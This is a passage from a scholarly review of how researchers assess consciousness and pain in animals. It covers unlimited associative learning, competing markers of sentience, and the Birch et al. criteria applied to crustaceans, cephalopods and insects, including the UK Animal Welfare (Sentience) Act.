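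By late 2026, two senior researchers, Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, had argued in *Neuron* that the grand theories of consciousness have not proved their worth, as Highfield reports in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (2026). An essay in The Transmitter, *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (2026), attributes the field's impasse to the assumption that waking life is a stream of conscious representations. If that assumption is wrong, checklists that start from a continuous, unified scene may describe even human experience badly, before anyone applies them to other species.

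A preprint that The Transmitter covered in *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (2026) reports that awareness of an image does not always coincide with the brain activity that tracks it. Such activity is therefore an uncertain sign that an animal consciously sees the image.

Two other neuroscientists infer that the most basic form of consciousness arises in the brainstem, because electrical stimulation of the cortex can make people see light or hear sounds but almost never causes pain (Dolan, 2026, *Neuroscientists propose a surprising new home for consciousness*). The observation might also mean that pain depends on several cortical areas at once, so that stimulating one is not enough. If they are right about the brainstem, the lack of a neocortex is no reason to doubt that a fish feels pain, because all vertebrates have a brainstem.

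## Learning and the control of action as signs, 2007 to 2026

Some researchers start from evolution rather than from a theory of the human brain, and ask what consciousness enabled animals to do. In *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025) explain why this approach might work. If consciousness has a function, researchers can test whether a species performs it, even if its brain looks nothing like a mammal's.

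The simplest forms of learning, which Loeb had used to define consciousness, are too common to be a good sign of it. Birch (2020) points out in *The search for invertebrate consciousness* that a nematode worm with 302 neurons learns to avoid harmful things, and so does a rat's spinal cord disconnected from the brain. In 2007 Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka began publishing an argument for using a much richer kind of learning as a sign of consciousness, which they later called unlimited associative learning (UAL).

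### A marker borrowed from the origin of life

Ginsburg and Jablonka took their method from the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti. Scientists largely agree on a list of capacities that together suffice for life, such as having a boundary, a metabolism and a way to reproduce, even though they disagree about what life is. Gánti looked for one ability that could not have evolved without all of these capacities. He chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on so many different variations that real lineages could never produce them all. Ginsburg and Jablonka call such a sign an evolutionary transition marker, because its presence shows that the transition, here to life, is complete.

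Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, apply the method to consciousness in three steps. They begin with eight features that they expect most researchers to accept as together sufficient for experience. A creature with all eight has a brain that makes information widely available, binds separate qualities into whole objects and selects some stimuli for attention. The brain also represents the world and the body, integrates information over time and evaluates things as good or bad. The creature acts through a body it controls and distinguishes the effects of its own movements from external events.

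The second step is the claim that UAL needs all eight. Suppose a bird learns that a black-and-yellow buzzing insect with a certain smell will sting. The bird has to bind colour, sound and smell into one object and pick that object out from the background. It has to represent the insect to remember anything about it, and it has to register the sting as bad. When it turns its head and the insect's image moves across its eye, it must not mistake this for the insect flying away. The third step is the conclusion that an animal capable of UAL is conscious. Irvine (2021) calls this claim significant and novel in *Assessing unlimited associative learning as a transition marker*.

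The conclusion follows if both premises are true. The premise that UAL needs the eight features is fairly secure, partly because the features and the learning overlap. Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, say that UAL requires binding "by definition". The argument's strength therefore depends mostly on the other premise, that the eight features are enough for experience. The main support for that premise is agreement among researchers, which is incomplete. Higher-order theorists think a creature must also represent its own mental states, and Birch and colleagues reply that nobody has convincing evidence for this requirement. But nobody has directly shown that the eight features are enough without it either, because every creature that can confirm its experience in words has many other abilities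 as well.

Viruses seem to be a counterexample to Gánti's marker, since they have unlimited heredity but many biologists do not count them as alive. Birch and colleagues answer that viruses depend on living hosts, so a world of viruses alone could not have arisen. They argue similarly that an AI system that could learn without limit but lacked the eight features would owe its ability to the conscious people who designed it. On this view, UAL can still serve as an evolutionary marker, but researchers cannot use it to tell whether an artificial system is conscious.

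### Testing the parts of unlimited learning

Learning is "unlimited" in this sense if an animal could form more associations than it would ever have time to form. Birch and colleagues name five features of such learning, and experimenters can test most of them separately.

One is learning about a compound stimulus as a combination rather than as separate parts. In a test that Bronfman and colleagues describe, an animal learns that stimulus A and stimulus B each lead to a bad result alone but to a good one together. An animal that added up separate values would seem bound to fail, because if A and B are each worth −1, the pair should be worth −2, yet the animal has to approach it.

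However, adding could still be enough if the animal learned to expect something bad from the test chamber itself, worth −3, and treated each stimulus as worth +2. Either stimulus alone would then total −1, and the pair +1. The experimenter can rule this out by including trials in which the animal meets neither stimulus and nothing happens. The animal then learns that the chamber alone is worth 0, so each stimulus must be worth −1, and an animal that only adds would expect −2 from the pair.

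The stimulus must also be new to the animal and must not trigger a built-in response. Bronfman and colleagues therefore exclude the sea slug *Aplysia californica*, which can only adjust links between stimuli that already trigger its reflexes.

Second-order conditioning links one learned association to another. A rat first learns that a light predicts food. The experimenter then sounds a tone before the light and gives no food. If the rat comes to respond to the tone as it does to the light, it has learned about the tone from the light, which was itself a learned signal.

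In trace conditioning, a tone stops, a silence follows, and then a puff of air hits the animal's eye. To learn to blink at the right moment, the animal must retain something of the tone after it ends. In delay conditioning, which is easier, the tone is still sounding when the puff arrives.

The remaining feature is rapid revaluation, a quick change in behaviour when something gains or loses value. The lever test with devalued food measures this for outcomes, and experimenters can measure it for stimuli by switching which of two choices brings the reward.

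The table draws mainly on the surveys by Bronfman and colleagues and by Birch and colleagues. The fruit-fly result for gaps comes from Gottlieb's *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness* (2024), and the effects of hunger on flies and worms come from Klein and Barron's *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025).

| Feature | Rats, pigeons and goldfish | Octopuses | Honeybees and fruit flies | The nematode *C. elegans* |
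|---|---|---|---|---|
| New compound stimuli | Yes | Some evidence that they learn features as a whole | Yes, with visual patterns | Not shown; it learns about each part separately |
| Second-order conditioning | Yes | No test described | Yes, with smells | No test described |
| Learning across a gap | Yes | No test described | Flies manage up to 20 seconds with visual stimuli | Not shown; it learned only when the stimuli overlapped |
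| Rapid revaluation | Rats pass the lever test | No test described | Food cues attract flies only when they are hungry | Food cues lose some of their value after feeding |

The 20-second result for flies is important because the experiment used a visual stimulus, which disappears when the experimenter switches it off. Earlier experiments on insects used smells, which can linger, so Birch and colleagues could not be sure that the gap was empty.

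The evidence on revaluation distinguishes the animals least. Hunger changes how both flies and worms respond to food cues, but neither result shows that the animal quickly learned a new value for something.

The case is incomplete even for rats. As of 2020, Birch and colleagues knew of no experiment that had combined the components, for instance by requiring an animal to learn a chain of compound stimuli with gaps between them. They inferred that an animal with several of the components probably has them all, because the components depend on shared mechanisms. Damage to the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, impairs trace conditioning in people, rabbits and rats. If the inference is right, such damage should impair the other components too. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* recommends collecting several kinds of evidence in one species, since no single kind demonstrates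 consciousness.

Octopuses appear on most lists of conscious animals, but the table contains little about them. Much of the case for octopus UAL rests on their ability to learn routes and new actions, and on brain lobes that seem to function like the vertebrate hippocampus. In 2020 Birch and colleagues called their list of species a conjecture. Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, wrote that their survey had found UAL in all tested vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish. For octopuses, "conjecture" fits the evidence better.

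Snails might also turn out to have UAL. The pond snail *Lymnaea stagnalis* has shown second-order conditioning with simple tastes, and some land snails also learn in relatively advanced ways. Birch and colleagues knew of no experiments that tested such snails on compound stimuli with the methods they had in mind, so they considered their conclusion that snails lack UAL very tentative.

Because UAL shows that a transition is complete, it can also help date it. Jablonka and Ginsburg searched fossils for the brain structures that support UAL. They found that these structures first appeared in vertebrates and arthropods in the Cambrian period, about 540 to 485 million years ago. The octopus group appeared some 250 million years later. Jablonka and Ginsburg infer that consciousness evolved two or three times. The date may have to move back if UAL turns out to be more widespread. If the eight features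 are not enough for experience, the fossils show only when this way of learning evolved, not when consciousness did.

### Maps, choices and life histories

In a 2016 book, Todd Feinberg, a psychiatrist and neurologist, and Jon Mallatt, a biologist, set out two rules that gave a similar list of animals. The anatomical rule is that an animal has conscious images of the world if its brain contains detailed maps of its senses and these maps converge. In such a map, neighbouring points on the retina or skin send signals to neighbouring groups of neurons. Where the maps meet, a sight and a sound from the same place can activate the same region. The behavioural rule is that an animal has good and bad feelings if it can learn complex new actions from their consequences.

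By these rules, Feinberg and Mallatt counted vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods as conscious. Dissection alone can show that a fish meets the first rule, which makes the rule useful for species that are hard to train. But the rule assumes that an orderly map in the brain produces an experience of an orderly scene. Smell is a difficulty for it because people are conscious of smells, although the brain does not map them in this way.

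The biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein argued in 2016 that insects are conscious. They relied on the neuroscientist Bjorn Merker's theory that the midbrain, an old region beneath the cortex, is enough for experience because it models the moving animal in its surroundings. In insects, a structure called the central complex does a similar job.

Birch objects that the evidence for Merker's theory is weak even in people. Merker cited children born with severe damage to the cortex, who turned towards things and seemed to react with emotion to their siblings. But these children had varying amounts of cortex left. People with blindsight also have an intact midbrain, yet they report no visual experience in the affected part of their visual field.

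Klein and Barron later conceded that their earlier argument had generalised loosely from Merker's, and they replaced it with an account of how animals choose actions. A foraging bee needs nectar and pollen, but she also has to save energy, avoid predators and get home. Each possible action therefore has a separate expected value for each need. Klein and Barron think these values often cannot be combined in a simple weighted sum.

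A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose one flower patch offers 10 units of nectar and no pollen, a second offers 10 units of pollen and no nectar, and a third offers 4 units of each. If nectar has weight *w* and pollen has weight 1 − *w*, the patches score 10*w*, 10(1 − *w*) and 4. Whatever the weight, one of the first two scores at least 5, so the bee never chooses the third, even though it would be the best patch for a colony that urgently needs both foods.

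Klein and Barron argue that to compare such options, a brain has to combine what the animal senses, what it needs and what it has learned about value, and correct for the animal's own movement. They call this process a phenomenal interface. In insects, they locate it in the central complex and the mushroom bodies, which are centres for learning and memory. It represents the world from the animal's position and represents things in it as attractive or repellent. They take both to be basic features of subjective experience.

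They exclude *C. elegans*, although hunger alters its behaviour, because its drives seem to run in parallel and inhibit one another without entering a common framework. This reason is more informative than the size of the worm's brain, since recordings from its neurons could show that the reason is wrong.

Klein and Barron say they begin by assuming that activity in certain kinds of structure is enough for consciousness, so their account does not show that the interface produces experience. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who explained why some traits tend to pass on together by assuming that chromosomes had something to do with inheritance. He did not need to know how chromosomes carried traits. But Klein and Barron cannot check their account the way Morgan could check his, by counting which offspring had which traits, because nobody can count which animals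 have experiences.

*Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* reaches the opposite conclusion about insects because it requires an animal to model its own internal processing as well as the world and its body. It holds that insects lack the circuits for this. Insects do predict the results of their movements; a fly, for example, can cancel out the visual effect of its own turn. This supports Klein and Barron's case, but it does not show that insects monitor their own sensory processing. *Insect Consciousness* traces much of the disagreement to whether consciousness needs the specific brain structures found in people.

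In a 2023 book, the philosopher Walter Veit proposes that consciousness evolved to help animals divide limited time and energy among growing, feeding, staying safe and breeding throughout life. The best division changes with an animal's age and condition, and Veit calls the difficulty of this problem "pathological complexity". He suggests that good and bad feelings help by letting an animal compare very different options on a single scale. On this view, evaluation is the most basic part of experience, so an animal might feel something without being capable of UAL.

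Veit's proposal gives researchers a reason to compare how animals live, which tests of learning can miss. But every organism, even an oak tree, has a life history, and measuring how complex that history is would not show how much complexity requires feelings. Natural selection can also solve some trade-offs with fixed rules, such as when to stop growing and start breeding.

| Proposed sign | Premise linking it to experience | Animals included | Animals excluded or left open |
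|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited associative learning | Eight features are together enough for experience | Most vertebrates, some arthropods, and octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Snails, worms and others remain open |
| Converging maps and complex operant learning | Maps give conscious images, and such learning needs feelings | Vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods | Animals without such maps or learning |
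| A phenomenal interface | Certain structures for valuing actions are enough for experience | Vertebrates and insects, and perhaps others | *C. elegans*, plants and slime moulds |
| Complexity of life history | Feelings evolved to manage difficult trade-offs | Animals whose trade-offs are complex enough | Depends on where the threshold lies |

Most of these proposals include vertebrates and at least some insects. But their signs are not independent, because an animal that can combine information from its senses and weigh its needs will tend to show several of them.

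The proposals would lead to different conclusions if an animal turned out to have an unexpected ability. If a worm learned chains of new compound stimuli across gaps in time, for instance, Birch and colleagues would have to count it as conscious. Klein and Barron would want to know how its neurons did this, and under Feinberg and Mallatt's first rule the answer would still depend on whether the worm had sensory maps.

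Jablonka and Ginsburg have also proposed looking for signs of consciousness in what animals have caused to evolve. Some orchids mimic the look, feel and smell of a female bee so closely that males try to mate with them. Such precise mimicry could evolve only if male bees could tell better imitations from worse ones, so the flower is evidence of what the bees can distinguish. The stick insect's resemblance to a twig is similar evidence about its predators. This method works even for species that nobody has tested. But the orchid shows only that the bee discriminates and has preferences. To conclude that the bee feels anything, one still has to accept the argument from UAL.

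### Whether people can learn this way without awareness

The link between UAL and consciousness is easiest to test in people, because they can say what they noticed. Birch and colleagues predict that people who do not consciously experience a stimulus may still learn a simple association with it, but will not learn about it across a gap in time, use it in a chain of new compounds or quickly change the value they give it.

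Some experiments on trace conditioning support this. Gottlieb describes a 1998 study in which Clark and Squire played people a tone and, after a gap, blew a puff of air into their eyes. Only people who noticed that the tone came before the puff learned to blink in anticipation. People distracted by a film did not learn. In 2000 Manns, Clark and Squire asked one group to predict the puff and another to predict their own blinks, and only the group predicting the puff learned across the gap.

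These results may reflect attention rather than awareness. Watching a film draws attention away from the tone, and so does predicting one's own blinks. Attention can occur without awareness, since people with blindsight can direct attention to places where they report seeing nothing, and they then do better on tasks there. Learning the pattern may also have led people to notice it, rather than the reverse.

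A 2012 experiment on sleep points in the other direction. Arzi and colleagues played tones to sleeping people, followed by pleasant or unpleasant smells. The sleepers began to sniff more deeply at tones that had been paired with pleasant smells, and they still did so after waking, although they were unaware of having learned anything. Gottlieb counts this as trace conditioning during sleep.

If the sleepers did not experience the tones, the prediction about gaps is false, but they may have heard the tones and forgotten them. The task used simple tones rather than new compounds, so it does not show that all of UAL can occur without consciousness. The result does weaken trace conditioning as evidence of consciousness when an animal has shown no other component of UAL.

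*In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, cites experiments in which people learned simple fears of stimuli they did not consciously perceive. This is compatible with the theory, which treats such learning as limited. But researchers still have to show where unconscious learning stops, and the most direct tests would use the full set of UAL tasks. In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg were still predicting the results for masked stimuli and for people with blindsight.

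Advocates of other theories are not sure the tests will succeed. *Integrated world modeling theory expanded* takes no clear position on whether UAL has to be conscious, and suggests that much of the flexible learning that depends on the hippocampus and nearby areas could be unconscious.

### Objections from both sides

Gottlieb argues that even if trace conditioning depends on awareness in people, it is good evidence of consciousness in flies only under a few theories. Learning across the gap between stimuli seems to require working memory, and therefore the wide availability of information that workspace theorists equate with consciousness. Supporters of recurrent processing theory consider availability separate from experience. Many higher-order theorists would want evidence that the fly represents its own mental states, which a 20-second memory does not provide.

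Gottlieb counts an observation as evidence only if it makes the hypothesis probable and there is probably an explanatory connection between the two. A man who regularly takes his wife's contraceptive pills is almost certainly not pregnant, but his taking them is not evidence of this because the pills have nothing to do with it. Gottlieb allows that many theorists might accept UAL as evidence on a weaker standard, where evidence only has to raise the hypothesis's probability. His objection therefore weakens the case for UAL as proof of consciousness more than the case for UAL as a marker of it.

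Ginsburg and Jablonka have also changed how they interpret a failed test for UAL. In 2016, Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka called their list of features "individually necessary and jointly sufficient" for minimal consciousness, and said the same of the list's relation to UAL. If both statements are true, an animal is conscious if and only if it is capable of UAL, so a nematode without UAL is not conscious. In the 2020 version, the features are only sufficient, and an animal without UAL may or may not be conscious. The nematode's status therefore changed from unconscious to unknown without any new evidence about nematodes.

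The later version is easier to defend, but it still has to account for newborns, who feel hunger before they can show UAL. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that UAL marks the evolution of consciousness, not its development in an individual. They say a baby's brain already has the kind of organisation that evolved for UAL, and its activity is enough for experience. This is reasonable, but it gives more weight to the brain than to learning. For an unfamiliar species, learning tests may be the only way to find out which parts of the brain matter.

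Others think that UAL appears too late in evolution. Veit and the biologist Louis Irwin would accept a simpler capacity to evaluate things as enough for consciousness, so UAL might mark a well-developed form of experience rather than the first. Jablonka and Ginsburg answer that the relevant kind of evaluation needs the whole set of UAL abilities. Their claim would be supported if the abilities developed together and failed together after brain damage. It would be harder to maintain if an animal could weigh its needs flexibly but not learn about new compounds.

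Some commentators on a 2022 article by Jablonka and Ginsburg raised a more radical objection, that every living thing is sentient, including bacteria. In *Living and Experiencing*, Jablonka and Ginsburg ask what an unconscious bacterium would then be. They also point out that an animal under anaesthetic is unconscious although its cells are alive, so the sentience of cells, if it exists, must differ from the sentience of animals. The commentators therefore need to explain what they mean by calling bacteria sentient, though this argument does not prove that bacteria feel nothing.

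Humphrey objects that UAL may be a sign that information is widely available in an animal's brain, but not that the animal feels anything. As evidence of feeling, he looks for imaginative play, memory for past events and an understanding of others' minds, and he finds these only in some birds and mammals. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that UAL already requires the sense of self that is central to his theory. But the sense of self that UAL requires is an ability to tell one's own movements from outside events, and Humphrey could accept that a bee has this ability while still doubting that it feels anything.

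## Scoring the evidence for pain in crabs, octopuses and insects, 2014 to 2026

### Pain and the detection of harm

Advisers on animal welfare usually ask whether an animal can feel pain, which is a narrower question than whether it is conscious. They distinguish pain from nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli by receptors called nociceptors.

Nociception, the detection of harm, can happen without any feeling. When someone touches a hot stove, the hand starts to pull back before the pain begins. In *Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs*, Schnell, Browning and colleagues describe an experiment in which severed octopus arms, no longer attached to a brain, pulled away from pinches and acid but not from a gentle touch.

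Pain feels bad. In *Review of the Evidence of Sentience in Cephalopod Molluscs and Decapod Crustaceans*, Birch, Burn and colleagues (2021) distinguish this unpleasantness from the mere perception of an injury, and note that people take morphine to control the unpleasantness. Pain also gives people a strong urge to guard a burnt hand, look for a painkiller and stay away from whatever burnt them, though they may put up with the pain if they have a good enough reason.

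Researchers look for the same effects in animals. If an animal rubs or guards the exact spot of an injury, its brain probably represents where the injury is. If it accepts more harm for a larger reward, it seems to be weighing good against bad on a common scale, which pleasure and pain plausibly provide in people. It may also learn to avoid a place where something hurt it. The most persuasive sign is that injured animals seek out a painkiller that uninjured ones ignore, because the injured animals seem to want relief from a state they are in.

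### Experiments on crabs and octopuses

Hermit crabs live in empty snail shells and prefer the shells of some species to others. In 2009 Elwood and Appel gave hermit crabs small electric shocks inside their shells. Only shocked crabs left their shells, and they were less likely to leave a shell of the preferred species. Most crabs stayed, and the experimenters later offered each of them a new shell. According to *Pain experience in hermit crabs?*, the shocked crabs were more likely than the unshocked ones to move in, and they approached the new shell sooner and spent less time inspecting it. The shock changed the crabs' behavior after it had ended, which a simple withdrawal reflex would not do.

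A later experiment makes the trade-off harder to interpret. Hermit crabs were less likely to leave their shells during shocks if the water smelled of a predator, as expected if they were weighing one danger against another. But a strong smell unrelated to predators also kept them in their shells, so they may have been responding partly to strong smells in general.

Experimenters in Belfast studied learned avoidance in shore crabs. Bethe had judged the crabs incapable of it after little more than five exposures. The experimenters put each crab in a brightly lit tank with a dark shelter at either end. Shore crabs avoid bright light, so every crab went into a shelter at first. In one of the shelters, wires on the crab's legs gave it a shock every five seconds until it left or two minutes had passed. The experimenters started with 90 crabs but excluded seven that had shed two legs, leaving 83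 for analysis.

A shock in the first of the ten trials did not affect which shelter a crab chose next, but crabs that received one in the second trial were more likely to switch shelters in the third. Many crabs also walked out of the shock shelter into the light, and none walked out of the safe one. Crabs that had walked out entered a shelter again during the same trial 70 times, and they chose the safe one 64 of those times.

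In a final test, the experimenters turned some of the crabs round before releasing them. Of the 15 in this group that entered a shelter, 13 went to the shock shelter. The crabs had evidently learned to walk left or right rather than to recognise a dangerous place. They learned quickly and gave up a shelter they wanted in order to avoid the shocks, but this takes a less detailed memory than "place avoidance" suggests.

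In 2021 Robyn Crook published an experiment on whether octopuses seek relief. She used four groups of seven or eight pygmy octopuses and let each animal choose between two chambers with different patterns. She then injected some with acetic acid and shut them in the chamber they had preferred, which they later avoided. Another group got the same treatment, then received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and spent 20 minutes in the chamber they had liked less, which they came to prefer. Octopuses injected with salt water instead of acid kept their original preferences, with or without lidocaine. The acid also made octopuses tend the injected spot, and lidocaine stopped both this behaviour and the extra activity in their nerves.

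Schnell and colleagues point out that no control group was injected with acid, then with salt water, and then placed in the less favoured chamber. Without such a group, we can't tell whether the octopuses chose that chamber for the relief or only to avoid the one where the acid had hurt them. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* repeated this caution in October 2026.

### Eight criteria and a grade

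Researchers had been listing signs of pain for decades when Lynne Sneddon and colleagues published a list of 17 criteria in 2014. *Why Protect Decapod Crustaceans Used as Models in Biomedical Research* applied it to decapods, the group that includes crabs, lobsters and shrimps, and found that they met all 14 criteria that anyone had tested. But a long list can exaggerate the evidence. Schnell and colleagues note that Sneddon's list counts taking a painkiller and accepting a disadvantage to get one as separate signs, and that a reflex could meet the criterion of moving away from harm.

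The UK government was then deciding which animals a new welfare law should cover. It commissioned Birch and colleagues, through the London School of Economics (LSE), to review the evidence for decapods and cephalopods, which include octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses. They assessed more than 300 studies against eight criteria and rated their confidence that each group of animals met each criterion. "Very high" confidence means the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt. "High" means the reviewers are convinced but some doubt remains, and "medium" means they have concerns about how reliable the evidence is. "Low" and "very low" mean there is little or no good evidence either way, not that the animals probably fail the criterion.

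| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Caridean shrimps | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has nociceptors | Very high | High | High | High |
| Has brain regions that integrate information from several senses | Very high | Very high | Very high | Low |
| Has connections between the two | High | Low | Low | Low |
| Painkillers or similar substances change its response to harm | High | Very high | Medium | Medium |
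| Trades off harm against reward | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound | Very high | Very high | Medium | Low |
| Learns by association about harm | Very high | High | Low | Low |
| Values painkillers when injured | High | Very low | Very low | Very low |
| **Criteria met** | 7 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| **Evidence of sentience** | Very strong | Strong | Some | Unknown |

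A criterion counts towards the grade only if confidence that the animal meets it is high or very high. Meeting seven or eight criteria counts as very strong evidence, five or six as strong, three or four as substantial, and two as some evidence. If an animal meets one criterion or none, its sentience is "unknown" when the other signs are uncertain and "unlikely" when good studies show that they are absent. Squid and cuttlefish met four criteria. Hermit crabs and their relatives met three, as did the group containing clawed lobsters and crayfish.

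The eight criteria are not all independent. An animal with connections between nociceptors and integrative brain regions must have both nociceptors and those regions, so a single pathway meets three criteria. In a foreword to the review, the psychologist Nicola Clayton also wondered whether animals that meet one of the two criteria about painkillers tend to meet the other.

Birch and colleagues think that seeking painkillers is especially compelling evidence and that nociceptors alone are weak evidence, yet each counts as one criterion. They avoided numerical weights because any they chose would be partly arbitrary. But counting every criterion equally also gives them weights, and those weights don't match the researchers' own view of how strong each piece of evidence is.

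They also compared the scheme with what scientists already believe. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the scheme agrees with scientific opinion where that opinion is already firm.

### From a score to a law

Birch and colleagues recommended that UK law treat all cephalopods and decapods as sentient, including those with low scores. The law already protected all vertebrates, though scientists have studied only a few vertebrate species closely, so the reviewers thought it would be inconsistent to demand separate evidence for each of some 15,000 decapod species. In November 2021, the government announced that it would extend protection to both groups, according to LSE's *The science of feeling*.

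The UK's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 covers crabs and octopuses. It sets up a committee to report on whether ministers have properly considered animals' welfare when making policy. The Act does not itself ban any practice, such as boiling lobsters alive.

The Act turned a graded result into a yes-or-no one. It gives penaeid shrimps, which met one criterion, the same status as octopuses, which met seven. This is a sensible way to write a law, but it does not mean scientists have found that every species it covers feels pain. Birch and colleagues sometimes went further than their own grades supported. For example, they expressed "high confidence" that removing a crab's claws causes suffering, which assumes that crabs can suffer.

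### The same test for insects

The Act left out insects. According to The Biologist's *Six-legged suffering*, this omission prompted scientists including Birch to apply the eight criteria to them. In *Can insects feel pain?*, Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022) assessed adults and juveniles from six insect orders. Among adults, flies and mosquitoes met six criteria, as did cockroaches and termites. That is one more than true crabs met. Bees, wasps and ants met four, and beetles scored lowest.

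Some of the evidence for pain in insects resembles that for crabs. In *Is it time for insect researchers to consider their subjects' welfare?*, Crump, Gibbons and colleagues (2023) describe bumblebees that put up with unpleasant heat to drink sugar water. The bees made similar choices when presented with only the signals they had learned to associate with heat and sugar, so they were relying on memory and not just reacting to heat. Tobacco hornworm caterpillars also appear to tend the exact spot of an injury.

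In 2024 *Noxious stimulation induces self-protective behavior in bumblebees* added a fifth criterion to those met by bees, wasps and ants, which would raise the evidence for them from substantial to strong. The new evidence came from bumblebees, but the grade applies to the whole order. Most of the order's species are tiny, solitary, parasitic wasps that live very differently from bumblebees.

### Failing a test and never taking it

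Gibbons and colleagues found no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, and Birch and colleagues were not confident that any cephalopod or decapod had failed one. This lack of failures is limited evidence, because researchers have tested most of these animals on few of the criteria. AWRN's *Insect Sentience* (2023) includes a chart of the insect scores that marks "no research" with hatching and very low confidence in white. The 2021 table for crabs and octopuses put both cases under "very low".

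Equally capable animals can get different scores because researchers have studied some more than others. Suppose two species would each pass six of the eight tests, but researchers have run all eight on one species and only two, picked at random, on the other. The first species scores six, while the second scores 1.5 on average and at most two. The first would be rated as having strong evidence of sentience, and the second as having "some" evidence or as "unknown".

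Scores have changed as research has continued. *Impact of Lidocaine on Pain-Related Grooming in Cuttlefish* describes an experiment with six cuttlefish in each group. Schnell and colleagues report that cuttlefish injected with acid in one arm brushed the injected spot, while those given a sham injection did not. Because of this result, the reviewers raised their confidence from medium to high that cuttlefish protect themselves flexibly.

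*Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (2026), the final version of their update, counts six criteria as met for cuttlefish and five for squid, up from four each in 2021. The count for octopuses fell from seven to six because the reviewers, the same five people as in 2021, had lowered their confidence in the lidocaine result to medium over the missing control. This changed the rating of the evidence for octopuses from very strong to strong, although no new finding counted against them.

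*Behavioural Indicators of Pain and Suffering in Arthropods*, a 2023 review, found that most of the evidence came from crustaceans and insects. It found no studies of millipedes or horseshoe crabs that supported any of its criteria.

A few experiments look like failures. In one, injured honeybees did not take more morphine than uninjured ones. Crump and colleagues reply that insects lack the receptors that morphine acts on. The feeders with and without morphine were also side by side, so the bees would have had trouble connecting later relief with the right one.

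Barr and Elwood (2024), in *Effects of Acetic Acid and Morphine in Shore Crabs, Carcinus maenas*, injected acid into one leg of each crab. The crabs rubbed the leg and held it off the floor, and morphine did not reduce these responses. Barr and Elwood concluded that morphine is not a painkiller for crabs and treated the rubbing as evidence of pain.

Both explanations are plausible. But if researchers count a drug's success as evidence of pain and blame any failure on the drug, such experiments can raise an animal's score but hardly ever lower it. The clearest failures to meet a criterion are anatomical. *Short research summary*, an online discussion of the insect review, gives the example of sponges, which have no neurons and so cannot have nociceptors or brain regions.

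### Meeting the criteria without feeling

Sceptics object that an animal could meet the criteria and feel nothing. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework*, by Fischer, Gottlieb and colleagues, defends the scheme but lists several problem cases. An unconscious person meets four criteria by having nociceptors, integrative brain regions and connections between them, and by responding to painkillers. Rats protect themselves flexibly after surgeons disconnect or remove the upper parts of their brains, and cats in that condition can learn simple associations. Together, these cases meet every criterion except making trade-offs and seeking painkillers.

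The criteria concern the capacity for pain, and someone under anaesthetic can feel pain after waking up, so the unconscious person is not a clear counterexample. The rats are a stronger counterexample, provided that they feel nothing, as most researchers assume.

Trade-offs may not require feeling either. In *Animal sentience*, Browning and Birch discuss the biologist Marian Dawkins's objection that an animal need not consciously feel the states that make it avoid some things and seek others. If so, a bee's brain could weigh heat against sugar without any pleasure or pain. Browning and Birch call for better ways to distinguish conscious from unconscious versions of such states. Some sceptics add that feelings would require neurons an insect can hardly spare, and that simple artificial intelligence systems already produce adaptive behaviour without experience.

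The reviewers also use their terms inconsistently. Birch and colleagues define sentience as the capacity for any feeling, including joy and boredom, but nearly all their criteria concern harm. Gibbons and colleagues use the same criteria and call the results evidence for pain. Yet an animal can meet the criterion about drugs if an anti-anxiety drug changes its behaviour. One such drug makes fruit flies avoid light less, and Crump and colleagues concede that this result is not direct evidence of pain. An experiment on something like anxiety can therefore count towards a finding of "strong evidence for pain" in an insect. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain* objects to the narrow focus on pain for a different reason, arguing that the law should protect other parts of an animal's experience as well as its freedom from pain.

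### Deciding under uncertainty

Fischer and colleagues hold that if an animal meets five of the criteria, it is reckless to ignore the possibility that it suffers. They accept that meeting the criteria does not prove sentience, and they do not claim that meeting five makes sentience more likely than not.

They defend this threshold with a historical example. In 1970 the United States extended its Animal Welfare Act to birds, though not to those in laboratories or on farms. By their count, the evidence on birds published by 1969 would have met only three of the eight criteria. If it was right to protect birds on that evidence, they argue, a threshold of five is not too low.

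The comparison is weaker than it looks, since people may approve of the 1970 decision partly because later research supported it. Lawmakers may also have thought birds were more likely than insects to feel pain before they looked at any experiments. Fischer and colleagues reply that the idea of birds as mere automata was far more respectable then than now. Even so, the history is a reason to treat insects consistently with birds, but it does not show that five is the right number.

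Fischer and colleagues also want to reduce false alarms. They suggest that good evidence that a sign is absent should count against an animal, whereas the current scheme treats it the same as no evidence. They would also consider weighting the criteria differently. For example, seeking painkillers might be worth two points and learning one, with weak evidence earning a quarter of the available points. Researchers could then vary the weights and see whether the recommendation changes.

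Someone can doubt that insects feel pain and still take precautions. Fischer and colleagues cite the biologist Shelley Adamo, who does this in her own laboratory.

In *Invertebrate Consciousness* (2026), Paul and Mendl warned that welfare research of this kind should not replace the harder study of consciousness itself. They questioned whether complex cognition is necessarily a good marker of sentience, which matters for a scheme that counts learning and flexible decisions as evidence. They also argued that people need to understand consciousness better to direct their concern to the right animals. A regulator that can protect only some of the animals that might feel pain cannot choose among them by giving them all the benefit of the doubt.

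## From one verdict to a profile for each species, 2020 to 2025

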